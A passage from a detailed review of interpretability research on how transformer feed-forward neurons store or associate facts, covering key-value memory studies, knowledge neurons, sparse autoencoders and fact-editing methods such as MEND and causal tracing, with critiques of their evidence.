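| 6 | Military, ends with "base" or "bases" | Both | "Aircraft from all four carriers attacked the Australian base" |
| 10 | Being part of something | Semantic | "He was also a part of the Indian delegation" |
| 13 | Ends with a time range | Semantic | "Weekend tolls are in effect from 7:00 pm Friday until" |
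| 16 | Television shows | Semantic | "Time shifting viewing added 57 percent to the episode's" |

Shallow patterns were more common in layers 1 to 9 and semantic ones in layers 10 to 16. Geva and colleagues also found support for this in a test without annotators. For each of 1,600 keys, they deleted one word from each of the 50 prefixes that activated it most. Deleting the last word generally changed the key's activation more than deleting the first, but it had less effect in the upper layers, where the keys seem to depend more on the rest of the sentence.

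The students found a pattern for every key, but this is weak evidence because three similar prefixes out of 25 were enough to count as a pattern. Geva and colleagues argued that this would be unlikely with randomly chosen sentences, but they did not have the students annotate a random set for comparison. The 25 prefixes are also a tiny and unusual sample, since they are the ones that activate the neuron most strongly. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons are active on a typical input, so an average neuron is probably active for at least ten million prefixes in the training text. A pattern in the top 25 may not describe what the neuron does on the rest.

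Twenty-one of the 25 prefixes for one key in layer 5 ended with "press". Some were about pressing a button and others about press conferences, so the neuron apparently responded to the word regardless of its meaning. In higher layers it becomes harder to say what a key responds to. *MemoryLLM* (2026) objects that keys in the middle of a network are hard to trace back to words, because the residual stream has by then mixed in so much context. It proposes a new design that separates the feed-forward layers from the residual stream, leaving a finite set of possible inputs that researchers can check.

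### What a value predicts

A neuron's value vector has the same dimension as the residual stream, so one can read it as a prediction. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value vector by the model's output matrix, as if it were the final vector, and applied a softmax to get a probability for every word. This assumes that a direction in the residual stream means the same thing in every layer, an assumption they called naive.

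Geva and colleagues compared each value's top word with the word that followed the prefix that most activated its key. If that prefix was "twenty days in" and the next word in the training text was "jail", a match required the value to rank "jail" first out of about 270,000 words. The two words almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the match rate rose, reaching 3.5%, or about 140 of a layer's 4,096 neurons. They put the rate for a word picked at random at 0.0004%.

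That comparison makes the result look stronger than it is, because it treats all words as equally likely. About one word in twenty in English prose is "the", so a program that always guessed "the" might do better than 3.5%. Pairing each key with the value of a different neuron would have been a fairer baseline, since it would keep the common words and break only the link between key and value. But the test is also strict, because it counts only one prefix and one word per neuron. Even when the correct next word didn't come first, it tended to rank higher in the upper layers.

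Some neurons fitted the idea very well. Geva and colleagues took the 100 values that gave their top word the highest probability, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of them, the top word followed at least one of the 50 prefixes that most activated the matching key. One value in layer 15 had "part" as its top word, which followed 92% of its key's prefixes, including "owing in large". Another in layer 16 had "line", which followed 84%, including "one ship of the". For the neuron whose top word was "jail", the figure was only 4%.

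### From hundreds of neurons to one word

To see how the model combines these predictions, Geva and colleagues ran it on 4,000 prefixes from text it had not trained on. They compared the top word of each layer's output with the top words of all its values. In every layer, the output's top word matched none of the values' top words in at least about 68% of the examples, as with "Dublin". When a value did match, the word was often a very common one such as "the" or "of", or the prefix had fewer than five words. Single neurons may therefore handle some frequent patterns alone, but most predictions depend on many neurons.

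The layer then adds its output to the residual stream. For about a third of the examples, the stream's top word in the lowest few layers was already the model's final answer, and this share rose quickly from layer 10. A feed-forward layer usually left the stream's top word unchanged, even when the layer's output had a different top word. When the stream's top word did change, the new one was rarely the layer's top word and more often a compromise that had ranked first in neither the stream nor the layer's output. In 100 such cases from the final layer, the new word was related to the old one in 34, as when "gastric" became "stomach", and unrelated in 66, as when "people" became "same".

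### Next words instead of facts

Geva and colleagues tested whether neurons link patterns in a text to the next word, not whether they store facts. They never asked the model for a birthplace or a capital, and the patterns in their examples are mostly phrases, topics and grammatical habits. Completing "one ship of the" with "line" takes some knowledge of English and perhaps of naval history, but a model could learn it purely as a common phrase. The results therefore fit the association view as well as they fit the memory view.

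The "part of" key in layer 10 comes closest to the triples in LAMA. It responds to a relation whether the text is about a member of a delegation or a film, so it does not store a fact about either. A neuron that stored Dante's birthplace would have to respond to "Dante was born in" much more than to "Dante died in" or "Petrarch was born in", and its value would have to favour "Florence". Because layers combine neurons, the model could also answer correctly without any one neuron storing the fact. One neuron might favour Italian names after "Dante", another might favour cities after "born in", and "Florence" might score highest because both favour it.

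The study also did not examine BERT. Geva and colleagues expected their findings to hold for it because its feed-forward layers have the same form, but they left testing this to future work. The experiment would need changes, because BERT uses the words after a blank as well as those before it. A trigger would have to be a whole sentence with a hidden word, and the value would have to predict that word.

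Another limitation is that Geva and colleagues never changed a neuron to see how it affected the answer. They also did not account for how attention brings information about a subject to the position where the model makes its prediction. Dai and colleagues, who introduced knowledge neurons, later intervened on individual neurons in BERT while testing it on facts.

### Values that promote concepts

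A follow-up study looked more closely at the values. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, began by working out how a single neuron affects the probability of a word. If the neuron has activation *m* and value *v*, it adds *mv* to the residual stream. Reading the stream through the output matrix, this multiplies the probability of a word *w* by

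exp(m e_w·v)

before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. Here e_w is the word's output vector. The dot product e_w·v never changes after training, while *m* depends on the input. In the toy layer, the first neuron multiplies the probability of "London" by 7.4, "the" by 0.37 and "Dublin" by 2.7. The second neuron does the same with "London" and "the" swapped. Together they multiply both of those words by 2.7 and "Dublin" by 7.4. A word that many neurons moderately favour can therefore beat one that a single neuron strongly favours.

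Geva, Caciularu and colleagues used the same 16-layer model and the smallest GPT-2, which has the same number of layers as BERT-base and the same layer width. Graduate students examined the 30 highest-scoring words for each of 280 values and looked for patterns shared by at least four. One value's list included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and another's included "largely", "rapidly" and "effectively". This time the study also used random vectors as a baseline. The table gives the percentage of top words that fitted a pattern. The percentages for the random vectors count every pattern, while the others leave out patterns made up only of punctuation and very common words.

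| | 16-layer model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Whole output of a layer | 19.7% | 11.8% |

More than twice as many top words fitted a pattern for single values as for random vectors. Unlike the agreement with next words in the first study, this held in the lower layers as well as the upper ones. Almost two thirds of the top words in GPT-2 fitted no pattern the students could find, though they probably missed some patterns because they saw the words without context and some were only fragments. The top words of a layer's whole output, which is the sum of its values, made less sense to the students than those of the individual values. This is a problem for explaining a prediction from its parts, because later layers receive only the sum.

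The first study had suggested that feed-forward layers might work by vetoing the top-ranked word. The follow-up tested this on 2,000 passages with a larger, 24-layer GPT-2, measuring how much the ten most influential neurons in a layer raised or lowered a word's score. When the eventual answer rose to first place and stayed there, the largest contribution averaged 8.5, enough to multiply the word's probability by about 4,900 before rescaling. When a word fell from first place, the average contribution was close to zero.

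High scores for rising words are expected, since a word must gain on its rivals to reach first place. The scores for falling words are more informative, and suggest that a word usually loses first place because neurons promote others above it. The veto explanation therefore seems wrong for most of the network. In the last few layers, though, some neurons strongly lowered the leading word's score. Fewer than 2% of the neurons produced most of these extreme effects, and they mainly promote either rare words or very common ones.

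Geva, Caciularu and colleagues also changed the activations of neurons to influence what GPT-2 wrote. They found ten values whose top words were associated with safety or politeness, such as "safe" and "thank", and set their activations to 3 for every input. On 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text, an automatic scorer rated 30.8% of the continuations as toxic, down from 58.5%. The model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose from 21.7 to 25.3. Ten other values, chosen by automatically scoring their top words, reduced toxicity only to 52.7%.

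This is causal evidence that a value's top words can indicate its effect on the output. It doesn't test the keys, because the researchers set the activations themselves. It also doesn't test factual recall, which is different from promoting polite words. The study looked only at causal language models and left masked models such as BERT for later work. Its central calculation also suits causal models better, since BERT rescales the residual stream after every addition.

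### Feed-forward neurons and sparse autoencoders

Many neurons respond to several unrelated patterns, which makes them hard to interpret. Researchers therefore began to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break a layer's output into simpler features. It turns the output *y* into a longer list of activations, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild *y* from them:

ŷ = ReLU(yA + a)B + b

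where *A* and *B* are weight matrices and *a* and *b* are constant terms. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding *y* accurately with as few active features as possible. The hope is that each feature will then stand for one recognizable thing.

The formula is almost the same as that of a feed-forward layer, with *A* holding the keys and *B* the values. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) asked whether the second network was worthwhile. They compared autoencoders with the original neurons in five causal models, using tests designed for autoencoders. In recent models, unlike in BERT, each feed-forward neuron has two sets of incoming weights. Its activation is the product of the two results, so a single key no longer describes what activates it.

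The table gives results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 9,216 neurons per layer. The autoencoder had about 16,000 features. The column for the ten strongest neurons shows results with all other activations set to zero for each input.

| Test | Autoencoder | All neurons | Ten strongest neurons | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in the layer's output reproduced | 0.699 | 1.000 | 0.160 | 1.000 |
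| Accuracy of classifiers using a few features | 0.846 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| How well a description predicts activity | 0.782 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Separation of two correlated properties | 0.170 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |

For the third row, a language model wrote a short description of what activated each feature and used it to predict whether the feature would be active in other texts. Ye and colleagues concluded that autoencoders have only a limited advantage. The autoencoder separated correlated properties four times as well as the neurons did, but the researchers considered that test unstable.

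Both methods look less impressive when compared with their scores on random weights. Descriptions predicted the neurons' activity only slightly better in the trained model (0.710) than in a network with random weights (0.679). In the first row, the ten strongest neurons reproduced only 16% of the variation in the layer's output, and 24% in a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the layer's output therefore comes from the many weaker neurons, which agrees with Geva and colleagues' finding that hundreds of neurons combine.

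A member of Ye and colleagues' team also judged 50 features from each source by hand, using the ten texts that activated each feature most. Only 14 of the 50 neurons had a clear pattern, compared with 15 of the 50 autoencoder features. In the first study, students had found a pattern for every key. However, the two studies used different models, texts and standards. The students needed only three similar prefixes out of 25, while this annotator rejected features without a clear overall pattern.

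The methods can find different features even when their scores are similar. In a transcoder, a related network trained to predict a layer's output from its input, 66% of the features did not closely match any neuron's value. Ye and colleagues could not tell whether the transcoder had split the neurons into simpler parts or learned features that the original layer does not use.

The test most relevant to facts used several attributes of the same thing, such as Japan's capital and its continent. Researchers edited the features connected with one attribute and checked whether the model's answer changed for that attribute and stayed the same for the others. Editing neurons changed the answer for the intended attribute only 1.2% of the time, and editing autoencoder features only 0.2%. Answers for the other attributes stayed the same 95.2% of the time with neurons and 98.5% with autoencoder features,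 but an edit with no effect would score 100% on that measure.

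## The view that a fact depends on a few neurons

Ye and colleagues' edits to single neurons rarely changed the intended answer, but four years earlier Dai and colleagues had reported more success with BERT-base. They treated feed-forward layers as memories, as Geva and colleagues had, and used cloze queries to look for the neurons that raise the probability of the correct answer. They called these knowledge neurons. In their view, a fact such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin) depends on a few of BERT-base's 36,864 feed-forward neurons, and someone who finds them can weaken, strengthen or replace the fact.

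### From several queries to a few neurons

Dai and colleagues took their queries from ParaRel, Elazar and colleagues' collection of reworded templates. They kept the 34 relations with at least four templates, which gave 27,738 facts and about nine queries per fact. For each fact, their program does the following:

1. It puts the subject into every template for the relation and leaves the answer blank, as in "The capital of Ireland is [MASK]".
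2. For each query, it scores every feed-forward neuron by its contribution to the probability of the correct answer.
3. For each query, it keeps the neurons that score more than 0.2 times the highest score.
4. It keeps only those neurons that pass step 3 for a large enough share of the queries, initially 70%.

Step 4 is meant to remove neurons that respond to grammar or to a particular phrase. Dai and colleagues assumed that different wordings of a fact share the neurons that express it and few other neurons. But the wordings also share a subject, a relation and an answer. A neuron that makes "Dublin" more likely after any mention of Ireland would therefore pass this step, and so would one that makes city names more likely whenever the text is about capitals.

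The program also scores neurons only at the position of the blank. It ignores a neuron's activity at the word "Ireland", even if attention carries the result to the blank. This may be one reason why most of the neurons it found were in BERT's topmost layers, since the blank position has no information about Ireland until attention brings it there.

### What the score measures

Suppose a neuron has activation *a* when BERT processes a query, and let P(x) be the probability of the correct answer when an experimenter sets that activation to *x* instead. Dai and colleagues define the neuron's score as

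score = a ∫₀¹ P′(ta) dt

where P′ is the slope of P and *t* runs from 0 to 1. This is a version of integrated gradients, a general method for dividing a network's output among its parts. The program approximates the integral in 20 steps:

score ≈ (a/20) Σ P′(ka/20), with *k* running from 1 to 20.

By the chain rule, the derivative of P(ta) with respect to *t* is aP′(ta), so the integral reduces to

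score = P(a) − P(0).

If the probability of "Dublin" is 0.2 with the neuron switched off and 0.6 at its normal activation, the score is 0.4, regardless of the probabilities at activations in between. Running BERT twice would give this number exactly, so computing 20 gradients seems an indirect way to get it.

Their advantage is speed, because a single gradient computation gives the slopes for all 3,072 neurons in a layer. A program can scale the whole layer up from zero and score all of its neurons in 20 steps. The published formula changes one neuron at a time, but the reported running time suggests that Dai and colleagues scaled whole layers together. They needed 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine queries. Changing one neuron at a time would take 36,864 × 20 × 9 gradient computations, which in 13.3 seconds is about 500,000 per second. Going layer by layer would take 12 × 20 × 9, or about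 160 per second, which is far more realistic for the graphics processors they used.

The two procedures can give different scores. When the whole layer changes together, its neurons' scores add up to the effect of switching off the layer. For example, a layer might have two identical neurons, either of which is enough to raise the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, and no others that matter. Switching off one has no effect, so each scores 0 on its own, but scaling the layer gives each a score of 0.2. If BERT needed both neurons to reach 0.6, each would score 0.4 on its own and still only 0.2 with the layer. A neuron's score from a scaled layer therefore doesn't predict the effect of removing that neuron, which has to be measured in a separate experiment.

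### Why the number is about four

Dai and colleagues found an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact. For comparison, they repeated the procedure using each neuron's activation as its score, which does not depend on the correct answer.

| | Scored by attribution | Scored by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
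| Shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |

The first row is weak evidence of how many neurons a fact depends on, because Dai and colleagues adjusted the 70% threshold for each relation, in five-point steps, until the average number of neurons was between 2 and 5. They did this for both scoring methods, so scores that have nothing to do with the answer also produced about four neurons per fact. The cutoff in step 3 is also relative, so it keeps at least one neuron for every query even if no neuron has much effect.

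The overlaps are more informative because the tuning does not determine them. Scoring by activation mostly picked neurons that are active for all kinds of queries, while attribution picked different neurons for different relations.

Facts in the same relation often share neurons, though. Each fact has an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons, and two facts in the same relation share an average of 1.23. A randomly chosen knowledge neuron of one fact will therefore also belong to roughly 30% of the other facts in its relation, or about 240 facts, given an average of 816 per relation. Some of these neurons may respond to the relation in general, and others may favour an answer that many subjects have in common, such as "French" for native language. Dai and colleagues did not separate pairs of facts with the same answer from pairs with different answers, which would have helped to distinguish these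 cases.

### Switching neurons off and turning them up

When Dai and colleagues set the activations of a fact's knowledge neurons to zero, the probability of the correct answer fell by 29.03% on average. When they doubled the activations, it rose by 31.17%. For neurons chosen by activation instead of attribution, zeroing lowered the probability by 1.47% and doubling lowered it by 1.27%. Attribution was clearly better than activation at finding neurons that influence the answer.

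These changes are relative, so an answer with a probability of 60% would fall to about 43% with its knowledge neurons turned off, and might well still rank first. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the same method to find neurons for grammatical number. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, their paper, reports that changing knowledge neurons shifts the probabilities but has only a limited effect on which answer ranks first.

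Part of the 29% drop also follows from how the neurons are selected. A neuron gets a high score because raising its activation from zero raises the probability of the answer, so switching it off should lower that probability again. Doubling the activation is a more independent test, because the score covers only the range between zero and the normal activation.

Switching off the knowledge neurons leaves, on average, about 71% of the probability. This counts against the claim that a fact depends on them, although BERT might have backup neurons. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) describes research on "degenerate" knowledge neurons, where separate subsets of neurons could each express the same fact. Switching off one subset would then have little effect, as with the two identical neurons, and the fact would depend on more neurons than the method had selected.

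The developers behind an open-source program called *knowledge neurons* used it to repeat both experiments on a version of BERT-base that ignores capital letters. The results looked similar, except that switching neurons off affected unrelated facts slightly more than in the original experiments. The developers suspected that some of their "unrelated" queries expressed the same fact.

The developers' worked example looks for the neurons for France's capital using seven sentences whose answer is "Paris", but two of them express different facts. One is "The eiffel tower is situated in [MASK]" and the other is about the most populous city in France. Neurons common to all seven would therefore relate to Paris in general. The developers' list of planned improvements includes adding queries that express a different fact in the same words, which would help to remove neurons that respond only to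 the wording or the relation.

### Sentences that mention Ireland and Dublin

If knowledge neurons respond to a fact, they should be more active when a text states it than when a text merely mentions the same names. Dai and colleagues tested this on web pages found with Bing rather than on text from ParaRel. The fact's knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 in texts that contained both the subject and the answer, with the answer hidden. The average was 0.019 in texts that contained the subject but not necessarily the answer, with a random word hidden, and −0.018 in randomly chosen texts. For neurons picked by activation, the averages were similar across the three groups, between 2.2 and 2.5.

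The comparison is flawed because the hidden word in the first group is always the answer, such as a city, while in the other groups it could be "of" or "enjoy". Neurons that become active whenever the context suggests the hidden word is a city would produce much the same averages.

Some examples avoid this problem because the answer is hidden in all of them. The two neurons for Ireland's capital had an average activation of 5.77 for "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" and 1.27 for a sentence calling Dublin perhaps the most iconic destination in Ireland. The neurons for the birthplace of the footballer Cao Yunding averaged 3.58 for a text saying he was born in Shanghai in November 1989 and −0.30 for a text about him receiving a red card while playing for Shanghai Shenhua.

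A neuron that encoded only the association between "Ireland" and "Dublin" should be about equally active on such sentences. These examples are therefore evidence against the simplest form of the association view, though they are the extremes from up to ten texts per fact. They don't show that the neurons are specific to Ireland, because Dai and colleagues selected the neurons using templates about capitals, and neurons that respond to the word "capital" in any sentence would behave in the same way. A further test would be to measure how active Ireland's neurons are on "Paris is the capital of France" with "Paris" hidden. If they store Ireland's capital, they should be much less active there.

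### Writing in a new answer

To replace a fact, Dai and colleagues changed the outgoing weights of its neurons. They first excluded neurons that belonged to 10% or more of the facts in the same relation, to limit the damage to those facts. For each remaining neuron, they replaced the value vector *v* with

v − t + 8t′

where *t* is BERT's vector for the old answer and *t′* its vector for the new one. If the neuron has activation *m*, the edit adds m(8t′ − t) to the residual stream. BERT uses the same table of vectors to represent words and to score them, so this should raise the score of the new answer and lower that of the old one.

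They tried this on 340 facts that BERT had learned, ten from each relation. For each fact, they picked a random new answer of the same type as the old one, such as another city. After the edit, BERT ranked the new answer first for 117 facts (34.4%). For another 48, its top answer was neither the old one nor the new one. The same edit to random neurons never produced the new answer and changed BERT's top answer only 4.7% of the time.

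Changing four neurons out of 36,864 and getting the desired answer a third of the time is impressive. But random neurons are a weak baseline, because many are probably almost inactive at any given blank, and a neuron's value has little effect when the neuron is inactive. The edit also writes the new answer directly into the output, at eight times the weight used to remove the old one, so any neuron strongly active for the query might work, even one unrelated to the old answer. Dai and colleagues could have tested this by making the same edit to neurons chosen by activation. Their result shows that knowledge neurons are a good place to insert an answer, but not that the old answer was stored there.

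### Erasing a relation

Dai and colleagues also tried to remove whole relations that may involve sensitive personal information. For each relation, they took the 20 neurons that appeared most often among the knowledge neurons of its facts and set their value vectors to zero. They measured the effect by BERT's perplexity on the correct answers:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p(correct answer))

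A perplexity of 28 means that the correct answer has a typical probability of 1 in 28.

| Erased relation | Perplexity on that relation | Change | Change on other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 | +106.6% | +1.1% |
| Citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 | +36.7% | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 | +128.2% | +4.3% |
| Place of work | 58 → 140 | +141.2% | +10.1% |

The edits were selective, since perplexity rose far more on the erased relation than on the others, but "erased" is too strong a word. The typical probability of the correct answer fell only from 3.6% to 2.6% for citizenship, and from about 0.07% to 0.03% for birthplaces, so BERT gave most correct birthplaces very little probability even before the edit. Perplexity averages over every fact, including those BERT never knew, and it can double without changing any correct top answer. Testing whether the edit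 protects anyone's privacy would require counting the correct answers BERT still gives afterwards, preferably with reworded prompts.

### The edits in larger models

Dai and colleagues called their edits a proof of concept. In *Editing Large Language Models*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested knowledge-neuron edits on a 3-billion-parameter version of T5 and on GPT-J, a causal model with 6 billion parameters. They measured reliability (how often the model gives the new answer to the edited question), generality (how often it gives the new answer when the question is reworded) and locality (the share of unrelated questions for which its answer stays the same).

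The edits came from two collections, ZsRE and CounterFact. ZsRE consists of questions, with rewordings made by translating them into another language and back. Its locality questions are unrelated ones from Natural Questions. CounterFact consists of false statements for the model to adopt, and its locality questions are harder because they are about similar subjects with the same relation.

| Model | Edits | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
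|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 3 billion | ZsRE | 22.51% | 22.70% | 16.43% |
| T5, 3 billion | CounterFact | 47.86% | 46.78% | 57.10% |
| GPT-J | ZsRE | 11.34% | 9.40% | 90.03% |
| GPT-J | CounterFact | 1.66% | 1.38% | 58.28% |

In every row, generality is close to reliability, so edits that worked seem to have carried over to other wordings. But most edits did not work. The worst results are in the last row, where the edits hardly ever produced the new answer but changed about 42% of the answers they should have left alone. Several other methods had a reliability above 99% on GPT-J with the same edits, so the task was feasible.

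Yao and colleagues used someone else's implementation with its default settings, whereas Dai and colleagues had tuned the threshold separately for each relation, so better settings might have improved the scores. The results are also stronger evidence about the edit than about the fact's location, since a crude edit can fail even in the right place. They do show that researchers could not count on getting BERT-base's 34.4% success rate in other models.

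### Different wordings, different neurons

Step 4 of the original method relies on different wordings sharing neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, examined that assumption in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using 27,610 facts from ParaRel. They found the neurons for each wording separately and calculated

consistency = neurons found for more than one wording / neurons found for any wording

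If three wordings have four neurons each, and two of the neurons are each shared by two wordings, there are ten different neurons and the consistency is 0.2. Chen and colleagues classed a fact as inconsistent if it scored below 0.1. They repeated the analysis with two other attribution methods so that the result would not depend on one method.

| | GPT-2 | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
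| Inconsistent facts, original method | 44% | 60% | 84% |
| Inconsistent facts according to all three methods | 42% | 55% | 77% |
| Average consistency of the remaining facts, original method | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

A cutoff of 0.1 is lenient, and even for the facts that passed it, fewer than a quarter of the neurons were the same across wordings. Chen and colleagues concluded that, for inconsistent facts, the neurons are associated with the query rather than the fact.

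The scores alone don't establish this. Dai and colleagues expected each wording to bring up many neurons unrelated to the fact, so they discarded the ones that did not recur. A fact could have four neurons that appear for every wording and still score below 0.1 if the wordings brought up more than 36 others in total. Some of the queries also suit causal models badly because the blank comes before the end, as in "Joe Torre plays in [MASK] position". The *knowledge neurons* developers considered ParaRel unsuitable for GPT-type models for this reason.

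The editing experiments are a better test. Chen and colleagues tried to erase facts by setting the weights of the facts' neurons to zero. The table shows the results for inconsistent facts in Llama 3 8B. The first three measures range from 0 to 1, and the last column shows the increase in the model's perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text.

| Neurons set to zero | Reliability | Generality | Locality | Rise in perplexity |
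|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Found for any wording | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| High scores across wordings | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

Removing the neurons for one wording of a fact almost never affected the model's answers to the other wordings. For consistent facts, the same edit had a generality of 0.30. Removing the neurons for all the wordings did carry over, but it changed half of the unrelated answers and doubled the model's perplexity. Neither edit would be much use for deleting a fact in practice, because the deletion has to hold for every wording without damaging the rest of the model.

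For the last row, Chen and colleagues chose neurons using 0.7 times their average score over all the wordings minus 0.3 times the standard deviation. A neuron with scores of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 gets 0.21, while one with 0.9, 0 and 0 has the same average but gets only 0.08. This selection restored most of the generality with little damage. That weakens the conclusion that these facts have no neurons of their own, because some neurons evidently matter across wordings. Reliability stayed at about a third, however, so most attempts to erase a fact still failed on the original query.

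*One Mind, Many Tongues* takes the point about wording further and argues that researchers should use several queries in several languages to locate a fact, because a single query may locate it inaccurately.

Chen and colleagues also examined how a query activates one set of neurons and not another. They suppressed attention to the token positions that attention heads weighted most. The activations of the query's knowledge neurons fell sharply, while those of other neurons, including the ones found for other wordings of the same fact, changed much less. They concluded that attention selects the neurons and does not store the fact. The claim about selection is well supported, but the claim about storage is harder to establish in this way, because the subject's name reaches the blank only through attention, and cutting that off would remove the answer wherever the fact was stored.

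### Later methods for finding neurons

Finding the neurons that push towards an answer does not explain what activated them. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* calls the neurons that contribute directly to the prediction "value neurons" and adds a method for finding the "query neurons" that activate them. Its analysis covers both attention and feed-forward layers, so it can trace a fact beyond the feed-forward neurons nearest the output.

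In *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, Sato and Takagi (2025) applied the idea to MiniGPT-4, which feeds pictures into Llama 2 7B. For example, they had a program paint a bear out of a photograph and kept the feed-forward neurons whose activations changed most between the two versions. They then multiplied each activation by the gradient of the score for "bear" and kept the neurons with high results. This second filter is like integrated gradients with one step instead of 20.

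When Sato and Takagi added strong random noise to the selected neurons, the model described the bear as a "large, dark-haired man" standing on the same rocky outcropping. On 90 pictures, their neurons suppressed the target object better than those from two earlier methods. Naming a bear in a photograph is a different task from recalling where someone was born, so this is little evidence about facts like those in LAMA. The comparison is still relevant to how far such methods can be trusted to locate anything, because the three methods selected neurons in different parts of the same network. Sato and Takagi's neurons were mostly in the middle and later layers, while those from one of the older methods were in earlier layers and those from the other were heavily concentrated in the last layer.

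## Rewriting facts in feed-forward weights

The earliest methods for correcting facts in a language model worked without locating where the network stores them. Further training or a second network determined which weights to change. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, instead started from the view that feed-forward layers act as memories. They measured which parts of a GPT-type model retrieve a fact, then rewrote a single feed-forward matrix there.

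### Editors without a theory of location

The obvious way to change a fact is to train the model briefly on the new answer. Zhu, Rawat and colleagues tried this on BERT-base in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (2020). They first trained it on sentences expressing the T-REx facts, which raised its accuracy on them to 50.5%, and then changed the objects of 32 facts. After they trained only the last block on these 32 new facts, BERT gave the new answer for 82.5% of them when tested with different wordings, but its accuracy on all the other facts fell to 1.1%.

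They then limited how far training could move any weight θᵢ from its old value θᵢ⁰:

minimize the average loss on the new facts, subject to |θᵢ − θᵢ⁰| ≤ δ for every weight

With a well-chosen δ, BERT gave the new answer for 77.8% of the changed facts and kept an accuracy of 43.4% on the rest. When 512 facts were changed in the same block, these figures fell to 69.9% and 14.7%. The best block to train ranged from the last one for a few edits to the first one for many. Zhu and colleagues assumed that each fact was spread over many weights, and their method does not depend on where it is stored.

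De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, objected that a small change in the weights can still cause a large change in the answers, so they limited the change in the model's outputs instead. Their KnowledgeEditor is a hypernetwork, a network that computes weight changes for another network. It takes a question, the old answer, the new answer and the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would use, and predicts a change to each weight matrix. They trained it to make edits that produce the new answer while keeping the KL divergence between the original and edited models, summed over other questions, below a margin that gradually tightens.

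One of the models they edited was a BERT-base that labels claims as true or false. Each edit flips the label of one claim.

| Method | Claim flipped | Rewordings flipped | Other labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, first layer | 100% | 42.2% | 99.4% |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 100% | 95.6% | 87.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues' method, all layers | 100% | 83.3% | 94.1% |
| KnowledgeEditor | 98.8% | 82.7% | 98.1% |
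| KnowledgeEditor, trained with rewordings | 98.5% | 95.3% | 98.6% |

A version of KnowledgeEditor that limited changes to the weights instead of changes to the outputs kept only 45.1% of the other labels, which supports the objection. But flipping a label is an easy kind of edit, because a model can label a claim false without encoding what is true instead.

De Cao and colleagues also looked at which weights their editor changed in BART, which they had trained to answer questions. The largest changes were in the attention matrices that compute queries and keys, which determine where each position gets information from. This surprised them, and the memory view would not have predicted it either. But it is weak evidence against that view, because an editor can redirect attention away from a stored fact without changing the fact itself.

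KnowledgeEditor did not work on larger models. On GPT-J, it succeeded 1% of the time when Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, tested it. Their own editor, MEND, also transforms the fine-tuning gradient, but it uses the fact that this gradient has a simple form. If *u* is the vector entering a weight matrix at one position, and *g* is the gradient with respect to the vector coming out, the gradient for the whole matrix is

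g uᵀ

For a matrix of 10,000 by 10,000, this has 100 million entries, but the 20,000 numbers in *g* and *u* determine all of them. MEND's small network turns *g* and *u* into two new vectors of the same lengths, and the edit subtracts a multiple of their product from the matrix. Training uses the loss

0.1 × (−log p(new answer to a reworded question)) + KL(original model ‖ edited model) on an unrelated input

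so that the editor learns both to carry the change over to other wordings and to leave other answers alone.

MEND's edits to GPT-J succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 80% for fine-tuning, and damaged the model's other predictions less. However, the target of each edit was ten tokens that a smaller model had written to continue a Wikipedia passage, rather than a fact. On question-answering edits to an 11-billion-parameter T5, MEND scored 89%, fine-tuning 87% and KnowledgeEditor 4%.

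In one example, Mitchell and colleagues changed a small T5's answer to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" from Theresa May to Boris Johnson, and the model then also answered "Who is the UK PM?" with Johnson. When they edited the model to name Andrés Manuel López Obrador as president of Mexico, it also named him as vice president. MEND edits only the feed-forward layers in the last few blocks, but Mitchell and colleagues chose those layers without first looking for facts in them.

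### Three runs of the same sentence

Meng and colleagues looked for the word and layer at which the 48-layer GPT-2 XL retrieves a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the correct next word is "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the program saves the vector at every position and layer.
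2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the token vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell which building the sentence is about and usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, the program adds the same noise but puts back one saved vector, at one position and layer. The model computes everything after that as usual.

If one restored vector brings the answer back, it must carry information that the noise had removed. The measure of this is the vector's indirect effect:

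indirect effect = P(answer in the restored run) − P(answer in the corrupted run)

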